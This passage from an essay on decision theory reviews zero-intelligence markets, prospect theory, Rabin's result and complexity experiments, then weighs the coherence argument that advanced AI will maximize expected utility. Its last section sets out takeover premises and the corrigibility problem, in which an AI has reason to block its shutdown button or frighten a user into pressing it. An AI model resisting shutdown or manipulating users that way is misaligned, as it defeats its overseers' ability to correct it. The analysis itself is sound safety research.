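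### What happens when old quotes stay on the book

Gode and Sunder canceled every outstanding quote after each trade and had the traders draw new random prices, a rule that readers had mostly overlooked. Real exchanges usually keep unfilled orders on their books. In *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008) simulated markets with and without the cancellation rule, each with 200 random traders who were barred from trading at a loss.

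| 500 simulated markets for each rule | Average efficiency | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quotes canceled after each trade | 91.0% | 75.9% | 97.8% |
| Quotes stay until filled | 49.7% | 24.6% | 68.4% |

If quotes stay in place until the session ends, each trader gets only one random draw. A buyer who values the good at 10 and happens to bid 1 is stuck with that bid. Canceling the quotes gives her more chances to name a price that a seller will accept. LiCalzi and colleagues found that the market could still be highly efficient if it canceled only some of the quotes, as long as the designer chose the cancellation rate carefully.

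This finding supports the view that rules matter, but it also suggests that traders' abilities matter. A person whose bid attracts no seller can raise it without waiting for the auctioneer to clear all the quotes, so the clearing rule replaced an adjustment that human traders make themselves. Consistent with this explanation, *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that learning improved efficiency sharply when quotes stayed on the book and reduced it slightly when they did not.

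### Predictions from random trading

The random model also predicts some real behavior that standard theory misses. In theory, a legal maximum price above the equilibrium has no effect, because nobody needs to charge that much, but such limits did affect prices in laboratory markets with human traders. Ladley reports that when Gode and Sunder repeated the experiments with random traders, they reproduced five of seven effects that earlier researchers had attributed to strategy. A price limit rules out some of the high quotes that random sellers would otherwise make, so it can move prices without anyone planning a response. With human traders, the effect disappears if the limit is introduced after the market has settled, presumably because by then they have learned what to charge.

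Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, tested a related model on a real exchange. In their model, impatient traders place market orders, which buy or sell immediately at the best available price. Patient traders place limit orders, which name a price and wait. Both kinds arrive at random, and waiting limit orders are withdrawn at random. The model predicts the average spread, which is the gap between the best selling price and the best buying price:

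spread = (μ/α) × f(σδ/μ), where f(x) ≈ 0.28 + 1.86x^(3/4).

Here μ is the rate at which shares arrive in market orders, α is the rate at which shares arrive in limit orders per unit of logarithmic price, δ is the rate at which traders cancel limit orders, and σ is the size of an order. Market orders use up waiting limit orders and widen the gap, while new limit orders narrow it.

Farmer and colleagues derived this formula before they looked at the data, which covered eleven stocks on the London Stock Exchange over 21 months and about six million orders and cancellations. They measured the four quantities for each stock and used them to predict its average spread. The predictions explained 96% of the variation in average spread across stocks. A second formula explained 76% of the variation in how fast prices wandered. The only free parameter was the range of prices within which they counted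 orders.

These figures are impressive for a model without strategy, although they come from only eleven stocks. The model takes the flow of orders as given, so it can't explain why traders suddenly rush to sell, and Farmer and colleagues accept that explaining the level of a price requires intelligent agents. According to *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007), the model also fails to predict the absolute size of the effects or the correct form of the distributions. It works best on a relationship that the exchange's rules largely determine.

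### Efficient markets and clever traders

Random traders who avoid losses can reach 99% efficiency, so an efficient outcome is weak evidence that the traders in a market, whether people or language models, are maximizing anything. Tests that can distinguish people from random programs are more informative. Brewer and colleagues used one that recycled supply and demand, and Gjerstad and Shachat used one that measured how much prices varied.

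Intelligence can still raise a trader's own profit, despite the efficiency of random trading in the 1993 experiment, because efficiency measures the total gain regardless of who receives it. In the small market, a trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 adds 8 to the total whatever the price. If the buyer can get the price down from 9 to 3, her profit rises from 1 to 7 and the seller's falls by the same amount. In the market with ten sellers and five buyers, random trading at an average of $75 is perfectly efficient, but the buyers keep only half of the $250 they would receive at the competitive price.

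LiCalzi and colleagues therefore also judged their market rules by how well each helped traders obtain the profit they would make at the equilibrium price. Two families of rules did about equally well on total efficiency, but the one that canceled quotes according to their distance from the best prices was better at helping traders obtain that profit.

Skill can also change who gets the money. Cliff reports in *ZIP60* that zero-intelligence-plus traders outperformed people in experiments that mixed people and programs in one double auction. A trader in such a market has good reason to want a better strategy, even if the total gain is already close to its maximum and her improvement would not increase it.

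## The behavioral view: people depart from the model in systematic ways

Random choices can add up to an orderly market partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If half of a thousand shoppers overestimate what a coat is worth to them by $10 and the other half underestimate it by $10, total demand may come close to what the rational-agent model predicts. If they all overestimate it, the errors don't cancel. Behavioral economists argue that people's errors often run mostly in the same direction, which researchers can predict. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called these departures from the model "too systematic to be dismissed as random error".

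This argument meets Friedman on his own ground, because a rival model that predicts the errors should win by his test.

### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to violate the independence axiom. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave a version of these choices to 72 people. The payoffs were imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, when a typical Israeli family took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

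| Problem | Option | Payoff | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66, otherwise nothing | 18% |
| 1 | B | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 2 | C | 2,500 with probability 0.33, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| 2 | D | 2,400 with probability 0.34, otherwise nothing | 17% |

No utility function fits someone who chooses B and C. The zero point of utility is arbitrary, so let u(0) = 0. Choosing B over A then implies

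u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), and so 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500).

Choosing C over D implies the reverse, 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400).

To see how this violates independence, let X be a gamble that pays 2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing, and let Y be 2,400 for certain. The four options are then

A = 0.34X + 0.66(2,400) and B = 0.34Y + 0.66(2,400),

C = 0.34X + 0.66(0) and D = 0.34Y + 0.66(0).

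A and B share a 0.66 chance of 2,400, while C and D share a 0.66 chance of nothing. Under the axiom, a shared part makes no difference, so anyone who prefers B to A must prefer Y to X, and therefore D to C.

Occasional slips can't produce this result. Suppose everyone maximizes expected utility but sometimes ticks the wrong box. People who prefer Y intend to choose B and D, and people who prefer X intend to choose A and C. As long as they slip less than half the time, B and D will either both win a majority or both lose. In the experiment, B won and D lost, both by wide margins.

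Kahneman and Tversky found a similar reversal with simpler gambles. Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But when the researchers divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, and it violates independence too.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to account for such choices. It replaces utility with a value function v, which measures gains and losses from a reference point (usually the person's current position) instead of total wealth. It also replaces each probability p with a decision weight, using a weighting function w. In their later version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these functions for a typical subject:

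v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses;

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

The number 2.25 measures loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. A 10% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.19, and a 90% chance gets about 0.71.

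In the theory, a gamble that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise has the value w(p)v(x). For each of four gambles, the table shows the sure amount that has the same value, with the gamble's average payoff in brackets.

| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | $3.70 ($2.50) | $17.00 ($22.50) |
| Losing $25 | −$3.35 (−$2.50) | −$18.70 (−$22.50) |

On these numbers, people will overpay for a small chance of a prize and for insurance against an unlikely loss. They will also accept too little in exchange for a likely gain, and gamble to avoid a likely loss. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern.

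The weighting function also explains the Allais choices. In the 1992 version, raising the chance of a gain from 99% to certainty adds about 0.09 to its weight, while raising it from 33% to 34% adds only about 0.005. The extra percentage point is therefore worth more than the chance of another 100 pounds in the first problem, but less in the second.

In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing little except the currencies. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, they reported that the results held for 94% of the items, though the effects were often smaller than in the original. Of the 13 contrasts between problems that had motivated the theory, 12 replicated. The payoffs were again hypothetical, and the study doesn't show how people choose when they have real money at stake or a lot of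 practice.

### Rabin's calibration result

Since Bernoulli, economists have explained caution about gambles by assuming that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, the economist Matthew Rabin (2000) proved that this assumption can't sensibly explain caution about small gambles. Suppose Carla turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, and would do so however rich she was. If she maximizes the expected utility of her wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a trillion dollars.

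To see why, divide her possible wealth into slices of $110. When she turns down the small bet, she shows that the next slice up would add less utility than the $100 she might lose. That $100 is the top part of the slice below. Each dollar adds no more utility than the one before it, so the top $100 of a slice holds at most 10/11 of the slice's utility. Each slice is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the one beneath it. If S is the utility of the slice just below her present wealth, then

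all the slices above her present wealth, however many there are, add at most S × [10/11 + (10/11)² + …] = 10S;

the nine slices below it, which come to $990, are worth at least S × [1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁸] ≈ 13.6S.

Losing $1,000 would therefore cost her more utility than any prize could bring.

Rabin showed that a result almost as strange follows even without assuming that she would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever her wealth is below $350,000 must, at $340,000, also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

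Under prospect theory, Carla can refuse the small bet without this consequence. She refuses because, at any level of wealth, a loss of $100 counts more than twice as much as a gain of $100. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, she would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $3,000.

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj correctly objected in 2006 that the VNM axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of wealth. An agent who maximizes the expected utility of gains and losses satisfies all four axioms and isn't subject to Rabin's result. His proof therefore counts against a common application of expected utility theory, whereas the Allais choices count against the independence axiom itself. But an economist who defines outcomes as gains and losses can no longer treat two routes to the same bank balance as equivalent, and has to find out what each person regards as a gain.

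### Bounded rationality

In prospect theory, people still weigh every outcome of every option. Herbert Simon, a leading member of the Carnegie group whose studies of firms Nelson and Winter drew on, had already suggested a more drastic change. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that people lack both the information and the computing capacity to maximize, and that economists should describe the rules people use to look for options and decide when to stop. His approach became known as bounded rationality.

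One such rule, which Simon called satisficing, is to set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it. One of his examples is selling a house. If a seller receives one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000, and accepts the first offer of at least $280,000, she will wait five weeks and get $290,000 on average. She may raise her aspiration level if good offers come easily, and lower it if none come for months. She can follow this rule without knowing the range of possible offers.

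Some economists reply that a satisficer is maximizing once we include the time and effort she spends searching. But finding the best search plan is harder than choosing among known offers, so she would have to do even more calculation on this account. The two accounts also make different predictions. A satisficer looking for an apartment may rent a different one if the agent shows her the same apartments in a different order, while a maximizer who has seen them all will make the same choice in any order. But Simon's approach yields few predictions until a researcher finds out which rule people follow and where they set their aspirations.

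Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, argued that much of behavioral economics had dropped this project and gone back to Friedman's method. To choose the way prospect theory describes, a person would have to transform every payoff and every probability with a nonlinear function, multiply each transformed payoff by its transformed probability, and add up the results. This takes more calculation than expected utility theory does, and the extra parameters make the theory easier to fit to almost any data. Berg and Gigerenzer concluded that prospect theory is also an as-if model, and they wanted economists to study the steps people actually take to decide.

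With Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer had proposed a model of those steps in 2006, the priority heuristic. For gambles that involve only gains, it works as follows:

1. Compare the smallest payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff on offer, choose the gamble with the better one and stop.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest payoff. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower chance and stop.
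3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the largest payoff.

In the first Allais problem, the smallest payoffs are 0 and 2,400, which differ by more than 250, so the rule selects B at the first step. In the second problem, both smallest payoffs are 0, and their probabilities are nearly equal at 0.67 and 0.66. Neither comparison is decisive, so the rule selects C for its larger prize. The rule therefore reproduces the majority's choices without multiplying payoffs by probabilities.

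The rule would choose a certain $100 over a 99% chance of $900, so its inventors restricted it to gambles with fairly similar average payoffs. They had to specify the conditions under which the rule applies, just as Friedman did for the law of falling bodies.

Berg and Gigerenzer's description of prospect theory is fair, but it would not have troubled Friedman, who would have judged the theory only by how well it predicts. The missing account of how people reach their choices becomes a problem when we want to predict a different kind of agent. We can't tell from a curve fitted to human choices whether an agent that thinks faster or with less effort would follow the same curve, because the curve doesn't show what causes the pattern.

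### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for the cause by taking the risk out of lotteries. Subjects saw descriptions of 100 boxes of money. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, the subject would receive the contents of one random box. In the version Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the subject would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, or $22.50 for certain. Subjects chose between the boxes and a series of sure amounts, and the amount at which they switched showed how much they valued the boxes.

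A subject's attitude to risk can't affect what a mirror is worth to her. If she values the one in the example at anything other than $22.50, she is making a mistake that can cost her money. Yet Oprea's subjects undervalued mirrors like this one and overvalued those in which only a few boxes held money, much as they did with lotteries. The median subject gave the same answers in both treatments.

| Strength of the pattern in mirrors, as a share of its strength in lotteries | Fourfold pattern | Loss aversion |
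|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, online subjects | 97% | 80% |
| University students, with five times the stakes | 82% | 54% |

People who made larger errors of this kind with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payoffs, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of subjects showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, whereas we would expect all of them to do so if attitudes to risk were the whole cause. Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth. He claimed that people's valuations of lotteries are an unreliable guide to their real attitudes to risk or loss, not that they have no such attitudes.

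In another version, Oprea used four boxes instead of 100. Subjects had to value three boxes of $25 and one empty box, and the results barely changed, so the arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. He suggests that many people decide at the outset to make a rough guess instead of evaluating the boxes carefully. The pattern was stronger among subjects who answered quickly or inconsistently, or who admitted to paying little attention.

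### Complexity or confusion?

A simpler explanation is that many subjects did not understand what a mirror was. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn described a re-analysis he did with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Before starting, subjects had answered multiple-choice questions about how the boxes paid, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median subject valued mirrors at exactly what they paid and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

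Simonsohn also found that 21% of the subjects had valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers can produce what looks like the fourfold pattern. If the sure amounts run from $0 to $25 and a subject picks among them at random, her average answer will be about $12.50, which is far too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too little for one worth $22.50. People who were careless with both lotteries and mirrors would also create a correlation between their answers to the two.

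Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that he wrote the questions to train subjects, and that their error rate fell sharply as they worked through them. He argued that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among subjects who made no errors in training, the *average* valuation of mirrors still departed from their true value in the direction of prospect theory in every task, and about three-quarters of the individual departures were in that direction. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remained about as strong in this group.

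This reply shows that some careful subjects make the predicted mistakes even without risk. It doesn't fully answer the point about careless responses, which affect averages more than medians and push the averages in the same direction as the predicted mistakes. Even among subjects with no training errors, 12.4% valued a worse prospect above a better one.

A much larger set of experiments favors the critics, although it tested different patterns. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested the common-ratio effect and caution over small stakes with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. They highlighted the absence of risk in some of the riskless tasks and checked whether subjects had understood each one. When subjects were not confused, both patterns stayed strong in the risky tasks and weakened sharply in the riskless ones. But the experiments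 also showed that people can understand a task and still choose badly. The check on understanding missed many objectively poor choices in the riskless tasks, and it may also miss poor choices about risk.

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but denies that it counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, which apply to brightness and temperature as well as to money, so they expected similar patterns where there was no risk. They also wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". In Wakker's view, complexity helps to explain probability weighting and loss aversion rather than replacing them.

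Part of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for what a person would want if she judged correctly, while most economists use it for whatever she chooses. A psychologist can use prospect theory to forecast what people will pay for lottery tickets, whatever causes their choices. The cause matters more to someone deciding whether to respect people's choices or correct them, or predicting how someone who calculates better would choose.

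### Costs or tastes

A recent model shows what would follow if the departures come from complexity. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, identify the conditions under which an agent values a gamble at its expected utility minus a cost that depends only on the gamble's structure of probabilities. In one version, the cost κ depends on the number n of different possible payoffs:

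V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … − κ(n).

This formula can produce the Allais choices. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount, so that u(x) = x. Without the cost, she would choose A, which has an average payoff of 2,409, over B, which pays 2,400. But A has three possible payoffs and B has only one, so she chooses B if the two extra payoffs add more than 9 pounds to the cost. C and D have two possible payoffs each, so the cost is the same for both, and she chooses C because its average payoff is 825 and D's is 816.

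If cheaper computation brings the extra cost below 9 pounds, she chooses A and C and no longer violates independence. The common-ratio effect is harder to explain this way. An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200 on average, so considering a gamble with just two outcomes would have to cost her more than 200 pounds, about two days' income for a typical family, before she took the 3,000 instead. That cost could be smaller if extra money mattered less to her as she got richer, but she may also choose the 3,000 partly because she dislikes risking a sure gain. An agent with the same dislike could make the same choice even if it calculated instantly.

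Choices alone don't show which explanation is right. The same formula fits someone who finds complicated gambles hard to evaluate and someone who evaluates them easily but prefers simple ones. One way to distinguish the two is to see whether people change their minds once they notice the inconsistency. When Allais showed his problems to the statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility theory, Savage made the same inconsistent choices most people make, but later decided that one of them was a mistake and reversed it. Ordinary subjects may agree with him. Dong and Mononen cite a 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck in which subjects picked the rules they wanted their choices to satisfy, and 82% picked a restricted form of independence.

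If people depart from the model mostly because working out the best choice is hard, the departures should shrink in agents that compute more easily, including AI systems, and the rational-agent model may fit those agents better than it fits people. Oprea's students, who had higher stakes and stronger mathematical skills, fit this prediction by showing a weaker fourfold pattern even in lotteries. If the departures mostly reflect tastes, more computing power may not remove them, and the results from Bernheim and colleagues suggest that tastes play a large part in at least two of the patterns. Even the departures that come from difficulty may not shrink in proportion as arithmetic gets easier. Oprea's subjects made much the same mistakes when the sums were easy, and a machine that can multiply probabilities by payoffs with almost no effort still has to treat the choice as a problem that calls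 for multiplication.

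## The claim that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility

Some writers on AI risk expect advanced AI to fit the rational-agent model much better than people do, partly because machines can calculate more easily. They also argue, in what is called the coherence argument, that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return, and that a highly capable agent would not do this.

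### What Omohundro and Yudkowsky claim

The argument came into AI from economics. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Stephen Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves will converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. It has to decide which game to play and how to weigh one against the other. A utility function settles such conflicts by putting every outcome on one scale. Omohundro claimed that an agent without one has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit.

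Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a longer version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is a woman named Alice who trades fruit.

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts with | 8 | 1 |
| She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| She trades 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
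| She trades 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

She has lost three apples and gained nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most two, so no single exchange rate fits both trades. Yudkowsky calls her strategy dominated because another strategy, keeping her fruit, would have left her with more apples and no less of anything else.

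He applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives are saved. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million, and a dialysis machine that saves three people costs $100,000. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines could have saved 30 people with the same money. If the administrator wastes no money in this way, he must be spending as if he had put one price on a life, apart from complications with projects too big for his budget. He need not have any price in mind. If he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more than $600,000, any price between those two describes his choices equally well.

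Yudkowsky's claim about AI is also an as-if claim, whereas Omohundro's was about how the system works inside. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he adds that a powerful AI will look coherent to humans if they can't detect any of its mistakes.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. If an agent violates any of the VNM axioms, its own choices can leave it with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had.
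2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not make such choices.
3. So advanced AI will satisfy the axioms.
4. By the VNM theorem, it will then act as if it maximizes expected utility.

None of this implies danger, since an AI could be perfectly coherent and want only to keep an archive tidy. To reach the conclusion that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, the argument needs at least four more premises:

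5. The AI's utility function is about the state of the world, over long periods, and not about keeping rules such as "don't lie".
6. Its goals differ enough from ours that a world arranged to suit them would be terrible for people.
7. Resources, continued operation and protection from changes to its goals would help it achieve almost any such goal, so it will seek them.
8. It will be able to get them despite its developers' efforts.

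The fifth premise also keeps the conclusion from being trivially true, because a utility function that covers an agent's own actions can be made to fit any behavior.

Expected utility matters most for the last two premises, because MIRI's main technical evidence assumes it. In 2014 researchers there looked for a way to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it would let its developers correct it or shut it down. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post by Raemon on the forum LessWrong, reprints an account of the problem from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an AI maximizes a utility function U₁, and pressing a button would switch it to U₂, which rewards shutting down. The AI has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, because the switch would lead to a future that scores lower on U₁. Its designers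 could instead give it a single function that equals U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. But if the AI then expects a higher score from shutting down than from carrying on, it has a reason to frighten its user into pressing the button. The designers could rescale U₁ and U₂ so that the AI expects the same score either way, but the two scores would stay equal only until its prospects changed.

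These difficulties affect expected-utility maximizers. If a capable AI doesn't have to be one, designers have other options.

### Can an agent avoid losses without maximizing?

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the coherence argument and rejected its first two premises. The first fails for continuity, the axiom for which Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump. An AI that treated some outcome as infinitely bad would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This looks odd, but each payment removes a risk the AI wants to avoid. Bales thinks this is a limited problem for the argument, because economists can model agents without continuity or assume it as a simplification.

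The gap at completeness is more serious. The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the results that writers on AI call "coherence theorems" and found none stating that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. The VNM theorem doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Defenders reply that nobody lists every assumption when putting a theorem into ordinary English. That is fair, but anyone who applies the theorem to AI still has to explain why AI would have complete preferences.

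Suppose an AI that manages a charity's budget can bring about one of three results:

- **A:** 100 more people learn to read.
- **A−:** 99 more people learn to read.
- **B:** 50 more people live to sixty.

An AI might prefer A, which has 101 readers, to A−, which is the same but has 100, and have no preference between B and either of them. This is different from being indifferent. If the AI were indifferent between A− and B, one extra reader would make it prefer A to B, but it still has no preference. No utility function describes these preferences. If we treated the missing comparisons as ties, B would need the same utility as both A and A−, but A's utility is higher than A−'s.

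The AI has A. A trader offers to replace it with B, and says that he will then offer to replace B with A−.

| What the AI does | Result | Compared with keeping A |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first trade | A | The same |
| Accepts the first and refuses the second | B | Neither better nor worse |
| Accepts both | A− | Worse |

The agent doesn't prefer what it has to what the trader offers at either step, so it might accept both trades and lose a reader for nothing, but its preferences don't force it to. Thornley suggests that it could follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would then refuse to trade B for A−. It loses nothing by refusing, because it didn't prefer A− to B. The academic with circular preferences couldn't avoid her loss this way, because she strictly preferred to pay.

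Thornley shows that the rule also works in longer series of trades, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. The rule could go wrong only if it made the agent reject an option X for being worse than A and take an option Y that is worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse and kept A.

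### Reasons to fill the gaps

Even if nothing forces an agent to complete its preferences, it may have good reasons to do so. Suppose the charity's AI gives up 100 readers for 50 long lives in January, then gives up 60 long lives for 90 readers in June. It has made Alice's mistake, leaving the charity with ten fewer readers and ten fewer long lives. An AI with a fixed exchange rate between literacy and long life would not make both trades. Thornley's rule would also prevent the June trade, but only if the AI remembers the January trade and treats the two decisions as parts of one series. A fixed exchange rate is much easier to apply over thousands of decisions.

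Participants in the discussion under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* disagreed about how strong the pressure toward maximizing expected utility is. One argued that an AI capable of inventing important new technology would tend to modify itself until nobody could money-pump it, whether or not its developers wanted that. Another replied that developers have a reason to keep an AI's preferences incomplete, because an AI that ranks every possible state of the world might try to solve the Israeli-Palestinian conflict when its user only asked for a website. The second participant thought developers could probably train AI not to complete its preferences, but was very unsure whether they could train it to violate transitivity or independence.

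Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI that doesn't resist being shut down. A commenter pointed out that the designer also has to specify a rule for choosing between options the AI can't rank, and only some such rules are compatible with accepting shutdown. Thornley's argument shows that a capable agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, but it doesn't show whether training will produce such an agent.

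### Will AI avoid exploitable choices?

Bales first questions the second premise by pointing to organizations that survive fierce competition. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank three sites for a factory, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. In principle somebody could money-pump the board, but companies keep voting this way, so the danger must be small or the benefits of voting must outweigh it.

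He argues that AI would gain less from being immune to money pumps than it might seem. An AI loses nothing from a weakness that nobody exploits, and people usually take advantage of others through fraud, threats or better information, which immunity to money pumps doesn't prevent. Developers could instead spend the effort needed for immunity on making the AI better at something else, such as finance. Exact maximization is also computationally intractable for any agent that describes the world in fine detail. Even an AI that designs its own successor might not want to remove circular preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the circle might pay to exchange C for A, which the first AI would regard as paying for something worse.

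Bales acknowledges that the point about computation counts against perfect maximization but not against something close to it. He accepts the weaker premise that development will push AI toward maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that it often meets and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This seems right, and the push may be stronger for AI than for company boards. A company may run millions of copies of one AI system, so a trick that works on one copy will work on the others until the company fixes the weakness. But the company might fix it with a spending limit or a ban on repeated trades, which would leave the AI's preferences as inconsistent as before.

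### Economics as a precedent

In the discussion under Raemon's post in autumn 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit called VNM rationality a dead end and said that building it into toy models makes the problem of corrigibility somewhere between hard to think about and unsolvable. A defender replied that the VNM theorems are the best available for modeling rational agents and have been foundational to game theory and microeconomics. The defender compared rejecting their implications for AI to rejecting a prediction of Newton's theory of gravity because the theory has known holes.

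Kulveit replied that the axioms describe people, states, corporations and language models badly. He agreed that the theory was foundational, but said that game theorists often start from something the classical theory mispredicted and ask what it left out. He preferred models in which thinking uses up physical resources. He also asked why animals fit the axioms so poorly if evolution has been optimizing them for so long. Research that Bales cites weakens this last point, because in it many animals satisfy the axioms at least approximately, and more closely than humans do. One explanation is that a creature that makes finer distinctions has more chances to be inconsistent. If so, greater intelligence may not bring agents closer to the model.

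Another participant objected to the comparison with Newton, arguing that physicists know where Newton's theory fails and can prove it, but nobody has a comparable rule for when an intelligent agent will act like a utility maximizer. When a defender said that expected utility theory had made "tons of accurate predictions" in game theory and microeconomics, someone asked for three. A defender answered that the theory sometimes predicts the economy better than any rival, but gave no examples.

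Several successful predictions in economics don't need the VNM axioms, including the law of demand, the effect of a cigarette tax on retail prices, and the movement of double-auction prices toward equilibrium. Becker's model produces the law of demand even with shoppers who choose at random. Choices between gambles test the axioms more directly, and the results of the Allais problems count against independence. The record of economics therefore supports the prediction that AI agents will respond to prices and incentives, but gives much less support to the claim that a single utility function will describe all their choices.

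Yudkowsky doesn't base his argument on economics. In a published conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo program was much deeper evidence, because natural selection had shaped people for life on the savanna and they also went to the moon. When Ngo asked for examples of successful predictions, Yudkowsky said they were rare because the theory's deep predictions overlap with things people already knew, such as that they want some things more than others. Ngo thought a theory as powerful as Yudkowsky believed this one to be should also have predicted something new. The moon landing shows that general problem-solving ability can extend far beyond the conditions that produced it, but the engineers who achieved it would probably have answered Allais's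 problems as most people do, in a way that violates expected utility theory.

### Four ways to read the claim

The economists' positions help to separate several claims about AI that writers often run together.

| Reading | The claim about advanced AI | What its defenders would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| As-if prediction | Its choices will match those of a maximizer, whatever happens inside it. | The model predicts specified choices better than a rival model does. |
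| A priori deduction | Any competent pursuit of goals must be coherent. | The premises, including completeness, are true of the AI in question, and the conclusion rules something out. |
| Selection | Training and competition will remove exploitable behavior. | Incoherent choices cost the AI reward in training, training can produce more coherent alternatives, and the result lasts after training ends. |
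| Standard of good choice | An AI that isn't coherent is failing by its own standards. | The AI will come close to meeting the standard. |

Yudkowsky made one such as-if prediction when he told Ngo that a large neural network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and will usually allocate its limited resources by roughly multiplying the two weights. Researchers can test this prediction against the hypothesis that the AI follows rules or habits that depend on the situation.

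The money-pump arguments belong to the last row. They are criticisms of certain preferences, and criticism alone doesn't change an agent. Omohundro's self-improving AI offers a possible mechanism for change. It could notice an inconsistency, correct it as Savage did with his answers to Allais, and make the correction permanent by rewriting itself. But *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's argument as a forecast, points out that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to do this. An agent might know that its preferences are circular and be content to keep them.

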